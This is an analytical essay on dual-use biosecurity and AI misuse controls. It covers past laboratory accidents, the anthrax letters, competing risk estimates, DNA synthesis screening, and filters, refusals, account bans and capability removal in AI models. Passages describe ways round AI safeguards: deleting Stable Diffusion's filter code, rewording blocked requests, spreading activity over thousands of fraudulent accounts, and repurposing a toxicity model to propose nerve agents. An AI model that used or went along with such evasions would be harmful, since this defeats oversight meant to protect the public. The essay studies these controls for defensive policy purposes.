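In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and killed at least 66 people. The facility produced spores for a weapons programme that the Soviet Union had secretly continued after signing the 1972 treaty against biological weapons. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson et al., 2016) cites local accounts that the air filters failed during routine maintenance. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum et al., 2026) adds that someone had removed a clogged filter without replacing it, and that the machinery then ran for several hours. Workers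 had already complained about clogged filters and neglected checks.

Nobody meant to release the spores, so this was an accident, and ordinary biosafety would have prevented it. But calling it an accident doesn't explain why a plant was making anthrax for weapons in a city of 1.2 million people. A new filter would have made the plant safer for its neighbours, but the weapons would have been just as much of a threat to their intended targets. Enforcing the treaty would have dealt with both dangers. However, the treaty has no formal means of checking whether countries comply, as Alta Charo of the University of Wisconsin–Madison noted at the 2018 National Academies workshop.

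The secrecy around the weapons programme made the accident worse. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. The military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened. The health authorities might have saved more lives if they had known, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*.

Soviet doctors were still presenting the false meat story in 1988, when they brought it to the United States. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues thought it plausible but wanted more evidence, which they got when Russia let them visit the city in 1992. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) used interviews, gravestones and a list of the dead to work out where 66 of the victims had been during the day. They placed 57 in a narrow strip about four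 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Livestock had died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, two days before the first person fell ill. Meselson and colleagues estimated that the plant had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores.

The accident also drew attention to the weapons programme. According to the National Security Archive, after news of the deaths reached the West, American intelligence analysts went back to satellite images from that spring and found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound. Investigating an accident can therefore uncover misuse, which is a reason for the agencies that handle accidents and misuse to share information if they are separate.

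### The anthrax letters, 2001

In autumn 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores in the United States. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), 22 people developed anthrax and five died. Public health officials began the investigation, and the FBI took over when investigators found the letters and suspected a deliberate act.

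In February 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that Bruce Ivins had acted alone. Ivins was a researcher at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Investigators said they had traced the spores to a flask he was responsible for. Ivins had died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

If the FBI was right, Ivins combined Batalis's two pathways. He would have followed the scientist's pathway until he released the anthrax, with permission to handle it and the necessary skill and equipment. Screening customers would not have stopped him, because a researcher who already has the spores does not need to buy them. Sealed cabinets and air filters keep spores from drifting out of a laboratory but do not stop an authorised person from carrying them out.

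Some safeguards work against both mistakes and malicious insiders. At the Rotterdam laboratory that altered H5N1, staff handle animals in pairs so that each can catch the other's errors. The presence of a second person also makes it harder to steal a vial.

The case against Ivins remains in dispute. In 2011 a National Research Council committee reviewed the FBI's laboratory work and found that science alone did not establish the source of the anthrax (National Academies, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*). The panel thought the FBI had overstated the evidence linking the flask to the letters, as Thomas, Cloherty and Ryan (2011) reported in *Panel Review Questions FBI Theory in Anthrax Attacks After 9/11*. The review did not clear Ivins, because the government's case also rested on conventional detective work, but it weakened the part of the case that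 had seemed most objective. The FBI had also previously suspected another scientist, whom it later cleared.

The 2001 anthrax letters were clearly misuse, but that did not settle who was responsible. The investigation took almost nine years, reached six continents and involved 9,100 interviews, according to Harvard National Security Journal (2010). Tracing an agent to its source is supposed to deter attackers, but such a long investigation could give a careful attacker some encouragement.

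### Mishandled samples, 2014

In 2014, the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent out live anthrax, shipped a flu sample that contained H5N1 by mistake, and, in December, may have exposed a technician to Ebola virus after someone switched live and inactivated samples. None of these accidents involved malice. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015) that each time, staff took material out of a high-containment laboratory wrongly believing that it was harmless, or at least free of the dangerous virus. Good filters and well-trained staff in the sending laboratory could not protect people in the receiving laboratory, who did not know what they had been sent.

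Guards at the door would not have helped either, because the staff had permission to move the samples. A test for live bacteria would have caught the anthrax, and staff who want to know whether the bacteria are dead will cooperate with it. A thief would skip the test or hand in a different sample. The test could stop both mistakes and thefts only if someone other than the person moving the sample runs it.

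The forgotten smallpox vials on NIH's campus are a simpler case. Nobody knew about them, so nobody could guard them. A cleaner could have dropped them or a thief could have taken them, and an accurate inventory would have protected against both.

### Estimating deaths from accidents

During the funding pause that began in October 2014, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, tried to put a number on the danger. They estimated how many deaths to expect, on average, from one laboratory working for one year on a virulent flu virus that spreads easily between people. The calculation has four steps:

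1. **Infection.** American laboratories had reported four infections at biosafety level 3 during 2,044 laboratory-years of work with select agents. This gives a 0.2% chance of an infection in each laboratory-year.
2. **Spread.** Models put the chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying by 0.2% gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.
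3. **Deaths.** Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, then about 7 billion people. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus would kill between 1% and 60% of those infected, and gave a total of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths.
4. **Expected deaths.** Multiplying the chance of a pandemic by the number of deaths, they arrived at 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

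The third step appears to contain a slip. The inputs give about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The final figure of 2,000 fits a lower bound of 17 million, whereas 2 million would give 200.

An expected death toll of 2,000 per laboratory-year is an average. Almost every laboratory-year would cause no deaths, and a very rare one would cause millions. The estimate's range is also very wide, mainly because nobody can know how deadly a virus will be before it exists.

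Only the first step uses laboratory accident records. American laboratories reported 639 releases and 11 infections between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013). None of the infections killed anyone or spread to a second person, so the chance of spread has to come from simulations. Lipsitch and Inglesby called their calculation illustrative and gave reasons it could be too high or too low. Flu laboratories often take more precautions than level 3 requires, which would lower the risk. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included work at levels 2 and 4, so the true infection rate at level 3 must have been higher than 0.2%.

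#### Fouchier's reply

Ron Fouchier, who led the Rotterdam H5N1 experiments, used the same records in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) but reached a very different answer. He noted that none of the reported infections involved a virus, and so put the yearly chance of infection below 1 in 70,000 for each person with access to a laboratory. He then divided this by ten for his laboratory's airtight cabinets and experienced staff, by about three for vaccination, and by five for prompt treatment with antiviral drugs. With ten people working there, he expected less than one infection in a million years.

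Fouchier then divided the chance of spread by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus, by another 100 because the laboratory would quarantine anyone exposed, and by two because the virus had adapted to ferrets rather than people. He concluded that an infection would spread beyond the worker less than once in 33 billion years, and called the risk negligible.

Lipsitch and Inglesby objected to nearly every step of Fouchier's calculation. With no viral infections in 70,000 person-years, the usual statistical upper limit on the rate is 3 in 70,000, not 1 in 70,000, and many of those person-years were spent working with bacteria. Fouchier had no data for the factor of ten or for the quarantine factor. He also counted the benefits of vaccines and drugs twice, because the original infection rate already included many workers who had received them. They also noted that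 the experiments' stated purpose was to learn whether H5N1 could spread between people, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that ferret-adapted viruses pose little danger to people.

The most serious problem is that Fouchier multiplied the effects of his safeguards together as if they failed independently. His figure of one in 33 billion years therefore depends on the assumption that no single event will defeat several of them. If nobody notices an infection, the worker gets neither drugs nor quarantine. If someone carries a mislabelled sample to another building, as happened at the CDC, the cabinets, vaccinations and quarantine plan may all fail to help.

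Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that NIH hired to assess the research, later estimated that accidents across all such American research had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year of causing a pandemic. This is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, which was a similar range for a single laboratory, but far higher than Fouchier's.

### Why there is no comparable estimate for attacks

An estimate for deliberate attacks would need the same steps. The number of deaths in a pandemic would not change much, since a virus is equally deadly whoever releases it. The chance of spread would probably be higher, because an attacker could release the virus in several crowded places at once. The first step, the chance that someone releases the virus at all, is the difficult one to estimate.

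The accident rate comes from thousands of laboratory-years in which people did similar work and had a duty to report infections. Attacks are far rarer and less alike. Sahl and colleagues name two recent ones with anthrax, the 2001 letters and a failed attempt by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in 1993. Nobody can work out a yearly rate for flu attacks from those. Unlike accidents, attacks can also shift in response to safeguards, since a better lock on one laboratory may send a thief to another. And because published methods remain available permanently, an estimate of the risk of attack would have to account for what people will want and be able to do decades from now.

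*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis from 2016, described the risk of misuse as "especially difficult (if not impossible) to estimate with confidence". Lipsitch and Inglesby nevertheless asked experts to try to estimate it, considering theft by insiders, theft by outsiders, and the chance that someone would recreate a virus from a published paper. They thought theft was very unlikely at most laboratories but noted that scientists had used pathogens from their own laboratories to cause harm before. Many scientists dismissed the idea that someone would recreate a published virus, but Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted experts to analyse it before anyone ruled it out.

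The available figures are mostly judgements. Gryphon concluded that misuse was about as serious a risk as accidents. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* quantified this by doubling the accident estimate, so its figure for attacks depends entirely on the figure for accidents. A survey described in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill more than a billion people before 2100, but it did not separate accidents from attacks.

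This makes it hard to compare safeguards. A funding agency can estimate how many infections a new biosafety cabinet would prevent, but it has no similar way to estimate the benefit of a background check. If it counts only what it can measure, it will treat the risk of attack as zero.

### Openness and secrecy

Preventing accidents depends on people sharing information about what went wrong. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a review of laboratory infections that found no identifiable direct cause in most cases. They also said that underreporting is the norm worldwide. No-fault reporting is meant to fill such gaps. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), Ritterson and Casagrande, whose firm carried out the Gryphon assessment, also called for basic research on biosafety. Poor data directly affected the dispute over flu experiments, because neither side could find out how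 many laboratory-years there had been at biosafety level 3.

Secrecy also lets a known fault keep causing harm. Dhawan and colleagues found reports of 70 laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, 29 of which caused deaths. In the seven well-documented cases they studied, earlier safety problems and delays in telling the public were recurring features. In 1955 some batches of polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories contained live virus, which paralysed 164 people and killed ten. Investigators linked vaccine from a second company, Wyeth, to 37 more polio cases, but the report on Wyeth stayed confidential, even from public health authorities. The seven cases are a selection of famous failures, so they illustrate how secrecy can cause harm but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

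Preventing attacks often requires withholding information. As Batalis noted, scientific papers include detailed methods so that other scientists can repeat the work, and an attacker can follow the same instructions. The advisory board wanted to withhold the H5N1 methods in 2011 for this reason. Journals can ask authors to remove details, but participants at the 2018 National Academies workshop pointed out that many researchers now post papers online before journals review them.

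Withholding methods can also hinder defenders. CDC scientists reported that they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding mutations there that the ferret experiments had identified as dangerous. Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted that this had improved decisions, since nobody knew whether those strains were more dangerous than others. But if the mutations are a useful warning, health agencies need to know what they are. Publication can also reduce accidents by spreading safer techniques, though it allows a laboratory with weak containment to repeat a dangerous experiment.

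Scientists can avoid part of the conflict by treating different kinds of information differently. AI developers face the same conflict when they find a flaw in a model. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) proposes that the government publish its reviews of risky experiments in advance, and calls for "responsible publication" of the results. The public could then see who had approved an experiment and why, without necessarily receiving instructions for repeating it.

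Incident reports are harder to divide in this way. A report that a freezer alarm failed can help other laboratories check their own alarms, but a thief could also use it to choose a target. NIH's 2026 draft biosafety policy would put every incident report online. Removing the laboratory's name, or waiting until it has fixed the fault, would reduce the danger, but neighbours would then not know which laboratory had the problem, or would find out late.

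Accident and attack investigators also need different things from laboratory staff. No-fault reporting works only if people believe that admitting a mistake will not ruin them. After the anthrax letters, the FBI investigated every scientist who had access to Ivins's supply. Both kinds of investigator need to know about a missing vial, but a technician who notices one may hesitate to report it if detectives will be the first to respond.

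## Should controls go by what a system can do or by what its user intends?

A capability-based control applies because of what a system, material or experiment can do, regardless of anyone's purpose. A pharmacy, for example, locks up its morphine because of what the drug can do, and the lock applies to everyone on the staff. An intent-based control depends on a person's purpose or on signs of it, such as identity, affiliation or the wording of a request. A pharmacist applies one by asking customers for a prescription, which is evidence that they want the drug for a medical reason.

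Nobody can observe intent directly, so intent-based controls nearly always rely on signs of it, which people can fake, as when someone forges a prescription for morphine. Capability-based controls are harder to fool, but a lock on the morphine cabinet slows down an honest nurse as much as a thief. Capability-based controls can also reduce both misuse and accidents, whereas intent-based controls can prevent misuse but do little about accidents. A patient with a genuine prescription can still take too much by mistake, and checking the prescription more carefully will not prevent that.

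### A treaty that judges purpose

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union was breaking at Sverdlovsk, bans biological agents according to their purpose. According to the ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention*, the ban covers only types and quantities of agents "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A country may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb.

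The treaty has no list of forbidden agents, so it also covers pathogens that nobody has discovered or made yet. The July 2026 policy on dangerous research has no list either, but it applies to experiments based on their outcomes rather than on a hostile purpose.

In practice, the type and quantity of an agent serve as signs of purpose. A vaccine laboratory might need a few vials of anthrax bacteria but would struggle to justify a warehouse full of them. Even a few vials do not prove a peaceful purpose, since bacteria multiply. Equipment is harder still to judge, because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. When one country reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment the treaty covered, the United States objected. It argued that the treaty covers items whose design shows that they could only be used for weapons or were intended to be capable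 of such use. The ICRC comments that few weapons, pieces of equipment or means of delivery would meet these criteria.

Without formal checks on compliance, a government can also claim a peaceful purpose and refuse inspections. The purpose test is therefore useful for defining what is illegal but much less useful for finding out who is doing it.

### Checking both the DNA and the customer

Companies that make DNA to order can use both kinds of control. They can check capability by comparing the ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check intent by asking who the customer is and why they want the DNA. When a sequence matches, the company can examine the order more closely and still fill it if the customer and purpose are legitimate. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to want part of a dangerous virus.

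Companies began screening synthesis orders voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists built poliovirus by chemical synthesis and showed that making genes was a dual-use technology. Private groups had developed screening software by the mid-2000s. In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal research money, under a framework that the health department's ASPR describes in *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A year later Executive Order 14292 directed agencies to revise or replace the framework.

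The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group. Anyone who takes federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that print them, only from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and its penalties resemble those in the July policy on dangerous research.

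The policy does not cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal money. NTI notes that suppliers who serve customers with and without federal funding may decide to screen everyone, but that those whose customers are all privately funded have little reason to pay for screening.

Some of those who would have to comply want Congress to close the gap. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that leaders of American companies that make DNA signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would cover every supplier that sells to American customers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that the bill would provide for audits and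 adversarial testing, in which testers try to get dangerous orders through.

Even universal screening would leave problems. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relayed reactions that *Science* had gathered to the new US policy on synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but pointed out that an attacker could spread short orders among several suppliers, so that none would notice anything wrong. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said the policy exempts the many benchtop machines already in laboratories, and that scientists can alter a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA. She also objected that the policy applies only inside the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful on this point, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt American standards.

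Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set goals for 2030 that accept some gaps. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, while legitimate buyers can still get DNA cheaply and easily. They also want attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through. That may be hard to combine with certification, because scientists have to know which suppliers the government has approved, and an attacker can probably find out too.

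### Controls on AI models

AI developers can choose from a similar range of controls. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) traces misuse from the moment someone acquires the necessary abilities, through the harm, to the response, and describes several ways for developers to act early in this chain.

A developer can begin by filtering the training data so that the model never learns certain things. OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the data for its image generator DALL-E 2. This is a capability-based control, and it affects every user equally.

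Next, the developer can limit who gets the model. It can run the model only on its servers, so that people can use it without having a copy, or it can publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which lets anyone run and change it. Anderljung and Hazell mention that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, another image generator, could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Controls that operate during use therefore depend heavily on keeping the weights private.

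Verifying users is an intent-based control. A developer can check names against lists of known scammers, or against the US government's list of organisations subject to export restrictions. Like a background check on a scientist, this can miss someone who intends harm but has a clean record.

Refusing requests can be a control on capability or on intent. A filter that blocks every request for nerve agent recipes goes by capability, because no explanation from the user will change the result. If a filter allows a question about a network from a security company but blocks the same question from an anonymous user, it goes by intent. Developers differ widely in how much their models refuse. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that sort requests, to block advanced hacking queries, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. NIST reported that when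 British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking tasks.

Finally, the developer can ban accounts. Someone who asks one odd question may be curious, but a long series of them is better evidence of a plan. But a user can open another account after a ban, or spread the requests over many accounts from the start. According to Forkast, Anthropic alleged that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had held 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a reviewer looking at one account would have seen only a tiny part of the activity.

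### Why most flagged requests are innocent

If malicious requests are rare, even an accurate filter will flag mostly innocent ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious, and a filter catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The filter would flag 90 malicious requests and 9,999 innocent ones.

- Malicious requests flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90
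- Innocent requests flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Malicious share of all flags: 90 ÷ 10,089 = 0.9%

The filter flags about 111 innocent requests for every malicious one it stops. It still misses ten malicious requests. A developer who banned every flagged user would lose thousands of customers to remove a few dozen attackers.

A second check helps a great deal. If the developer sends the 10,089 flagged requests through another filter with the same error rates, it will flag 81 malicious requests and about 100 innocent ones, so around 45% of the remaining flags are malicious. This assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes. Ron Fouchier made a similar assumption when he treated his laboratory's safeguards as failing independently. But the filters' mistakes may well be related, because a virologist's innocent question that triggers one filter will probably trigger the next.

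The calculation also assumes that requests are fixed, but attackers reword theirs when a filter stops them. Anderljung and Hazell therefore see value in keeping the details of detection secret, just as speed cameras work better when drivers don't know where they are.

#### When the filter is worth having

A low share of malicious flags does not prove that a filter is a bad idea, because a misuse might be much worse than a refusal. Anderljung and Hazell call the general problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones, and they propose to judge it by multiplying two ratios:

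- **Value ratio** = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- **Targetedness ratio** = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

If the product is above 1, the control prevents more harm than the value it destroys. In the example, the filter catches 90% of the 100 misuses and 1% of the 999,900 legitimate uses. If a refusal prevents all of the harm or benefit, the product is about 0.009 times the ratio of harm to value. The filter is therefore worth having if an average misuse does more than about 111 times as much harm as an average legitimate use does good. That is easily true of requests that could lead to a deadly outbreak, but probably not of requests for fake restaurant reviews.

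The developer can also reduce how much an innocent user loses when flagged. If the developer asks flagged users to prove their identity instead of refusing them, innocent users might lose only a tenth of the value of their request. If the identity check still stops all the attackers the filter catches, the necessary ratio of harm to value falls from 111 to about 11.

The formula's inputs are hard to estimate. Nobody knows how many requests are malicious, since the ones that get past the filter look innocent. The average harm is even less certain where a single rare misuse could outweigh all the others. The formula is still useful for showing what people disagree about. Two people can want different filters because one expects more attackers, trusts the filter more, or places a higher value on the work it interrupts.

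### Screening out attackers or limiting access

A filter that looks for malice will do nothing about honest users who make mistakes. Another illustrative calculation shows how much this matters:

yearly harm = N × c × (m + e)

N is the number of people with access, m is the number of malicious attempts per person per year, e is the number of errors per person per year, and c is the chance that an attempt or error causes harm. The result is the expected number of harmful events per year.

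Suppose 1,000 people have access to the capability and c is 0.01. A developer can either screen out 90% of malicious attempts, which is an intent-based control, or halve the number of people with access, whatever their purposes. The table shows the results when errors are ten times as common as malicious attempts, and then when the reverse is true.

| Control | More errors (m = 0.001, e = 0.01) | More attempts (m = 0.01, e = 0.001) |
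|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Screen out 90% of attempts | 0.101 | 0.02 |
| Halve access | 0.055 | 0.055 |

Without any control, a harmful event happens about once every nine years, whether errors or attempts are more common. If errors are more common, very good screening extends this interval only to about ten years, while halving access extends it to 18. If attempts are more common, screening extends it to 50 years and is clearly the better choice. Between these two controls, screening is better whenever attempts are more than 1.25 times as common as errors.

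Halving access halves the harm in both cases, so it is the safer choice for someone who does not know m and e. Biologists are roughly in that position, since they have some records of laboratory infections but no usable rate of attacks. However, halving access also halves the benefits, which the formula leaves out.

The formula simplifies in several other ways. It gives attempts and errors the same chance of causing harm, although an attacker can keep trying and an honest user will usually stop when something goes wrong. It treats every harmful event as equally bad, although an attacker would choose the worst target available. It also assumes that everyone with access is alike. A developer would try to remove the riskiest half of its users, which would work better than removing a random half, but the attackers among them might switch to another company's model.

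Removing a capability from the model would lower c instead of N. Halving c has the same effect in the formula as halving N, and everyone keeps access to the rest of the model. Capability removal is therefore attractive if developers can do it.

### How well can developers remove a capability?

In October 2026 Moonshot tried to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company was about to publish the model's weights, which would let people run it on their own computers, where Moonshot could not refuse requests or ban accounts. It removed cyberattack material from the training text and from the exercises for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, while keeping general coding skills. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quoted the company as aiming not to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

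Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported results from Moonshot's test of how well models exploit real software flaws. A version of K3.1 Pro without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The cuts probably didn't remove more because finding a flaw to exploit it takes much the same knowledge as finding it to fix it, and Moonshot wanted to keep the model good at coding.

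On Moonshot's own test, the cuts limited how well the available open models scored. The uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, which scored 85.7%, but the released version did not. K3.1 Pro still did well on harder tests. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it performed about as well on three simulated networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, and described it as the first open-weight model to reach that level. The institute did not report a comparison with the uncut version, so the cuts may have mattered more on these networks than in Moonshot's test.

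#### Filtering biological data

Filtering may work better in biology, where some abilities depend on more specialised data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence from models trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary text. ESM3, which generates proteins, did noticeably worse on tasks about viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2, which works with whole genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The model was then poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect people.

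Some of the same researchers later trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people. It became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Filtering had weakened the model, but someone with the weights and the missing data could undo part of the effect.

Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose to control the data itself. More than 100 researchers had endorsed the general idea at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference. The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what a model could learn from it:

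- **Level 0** is the great majority of biological data, with no restrictions.
- **Level 1** could teach a model general patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes.
- **Level 2** concerns animal viruses with pandemic potential, and properties such as which species they can infect and how well they survive in the environment.
- **Level 3** concerns viruses likely to infect people, and how they spread, cause disease, evade immunity and resist treatment.
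- **Level 4** covers variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous in these ways than any known natural strain.

The data levels' names are modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated, so an experiment at biosafety level 2 could produce data at any data level. The properties at the higher data levels resemble the outcomes in the July 2026 policy on dangerous research.

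The data's level depends on capability, but access would also depend on the user. At the higher levels, scientists would have to prove their credentials and send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, instead of downloading a copy. The computer would log their activity and prevent them from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. Monitoring software could look for odd behaviour, such as a large download in the week before someone leaves a job. Such a download is a sign of intent to misuse the data, although the scientist could also be finishing a project before moving.

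The proposal applies mainly to new data, since governments cannot take back what is already public. It also assumes that a model needs data about a property to learn it. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will do from its sequence, without laboratory measurements. If models can work out the dangerous properties from ordinary sequences, the levels will restrict the wrong data. Bloomfield and colleagues call for experiments that add and remove particular datasets to see which ones matter. They would also lift restrictions on a pathogen during a serious outbreak, when health agencies need to share data quickly.

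### One capability with opposite purposes

Removing a capability makes little sense when beneficial and harmful uses both require it. In 2022, researchers at an American drug company published an example. They had built AI models to predict whether a molecule would be toxic, so that they could discard dangerous drug candidates. For a talk at a security conference, they made the system look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it produced about 40,000 molecules that were probably lethal, including a known nerve agent and others it predicted would be more toxic.

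The researchers used an ability the model already had. A model that can tell which molecules are poisonous can help someone avoid them or find them, and a company that removed this ability would have a worse tool for making safe drugs. The experiment stopped at predictions, so an attacker would still have to make a molecule and expose people to it to hurt anyone.

A check on the researchers' intentions would have found nothing wrong either. In *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology), Sam Weiss Evans stressed that they had worked for years without considering misuse, even though some of their work involved neurotoxins and Ebola. "We were naive," the researchers wrote. Evans concluded that good intentions are not enough to make research safe. Lists of known threats also have limited value, because many of the molecules were new. Evans wanted scientists to think about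 security throughout a project, with training and funding to support it. This might have helped the researchers notice the danger earlier, but it is hard to enforce, and many scientists already feel they lack time for dual-use reviews.

Anderljung and Hazell use the case to argue for controlling outputs. A company could keep such a model on its own servers and withhold any molecule above a certain predicted toxicity. Researchers who need the dangerous results, for example to develop an antidote, could apply for approval. The company could also keep a log for the police. Most chemists would still get what they need, because they are looking for molecules with low toxicity.

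A capable attacker could get around such controls by building another system, since the drug company's researchers used public data and software, and an old laptop was enough to run theirs. Anderljung and Hazell accept this but think it is still worth reducing the number of people who can do it. They expect controls outside AI to matter more, such as requiring companies that make chemicals to order to check what their customers want.

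### Controls on the model or defences further along

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think most of the effort should go into defences outside the model. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they argue that whether a capability is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare making an AI model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to obtain a password. The attacker might use AI to collect public information about a company's employees, choose a target and write a friendly email. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and a marketing department might ask for all of them. The plan is visible only in the attacker's own software, which combines the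 steps. A model that refused to write persuasive emails, to avoid helping the attacker, would therefore also turn away the marketing department.

A developer could give the model more context, such as the user's job, contacts and past messages, but this would put a lot of private information in a system that does not otherwise need it, where a thief could steal it. Against phishing, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer email filters, browsers that warn about fake websites, and employee training, all of which also work when the attacker does not use AI. For biological weapons, they would put the defences where an attacker has to obtain materials, as DNA screening does.

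They also worry that limits on capability will hurt defenders. Software companies use AI to find flaws in their own programs before attackers do. If developers made every model useless at this task, the companies would lose that tool, while a determined attacker could train another model. According to ChinaTechNews, Moonshot made a similar case for publishing model weights, arguing that more organisations could then inspect their own software, including old systems that receive little attention.

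Anderljung and Hazell agree that controls on capability are blunt and that a developer often cannot tell a hacker from a security professional. They generally prefer to act later, when there is more evidence of what someone is doing, as the police mostly do. They make an exception where the harm would be very large, later defences are weak, and there is a control that leaves most legitimate uses alone. Nuclear weapons are their clearest example. Nobody has a reliable defence against a nuclear missile, and threatening to retaliate is a dangerous way to prevent an attack, so governments try to limit who gets the weapons. The case for controlling capability is much weaker for phishing, because a company can block most of the emails and can usually recover from one that gets through.

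The main disagreement is whether later defences will be good enough in time. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulating AI's safety would be harder if people adopted it too fast for regulators to act in time. They wrote in 2025 that they had seen no such rapid adoption in tasks with serious consequences. But misuse does not require wide adoption, because one capable attacker may be enough, and that attacker does not have to wait for a hospital or a bank to approve the technology.

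The argument about context is strongest for tasks like writing an email, where the same words can serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. It is weaker for a request to make a virus spread more easily between people, which is dangerous even if the person asking is a careful scientist. Toxicity prediction falls somewhere in between, since most drug researchers want the model to predict which compounds are poisonous but have no use for a list of the worst poisons.

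Limits on capability can also give the later defences time to improve. AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. During those months, companies with closed models can still refuse requests and ban accounts, and everyone else has a chance to fix their software. Defences in biology take longer to build. The American DNA screening policy will not take full effect for almost a year, and even then a private buyer will be able to order from a supplier that does not screen.

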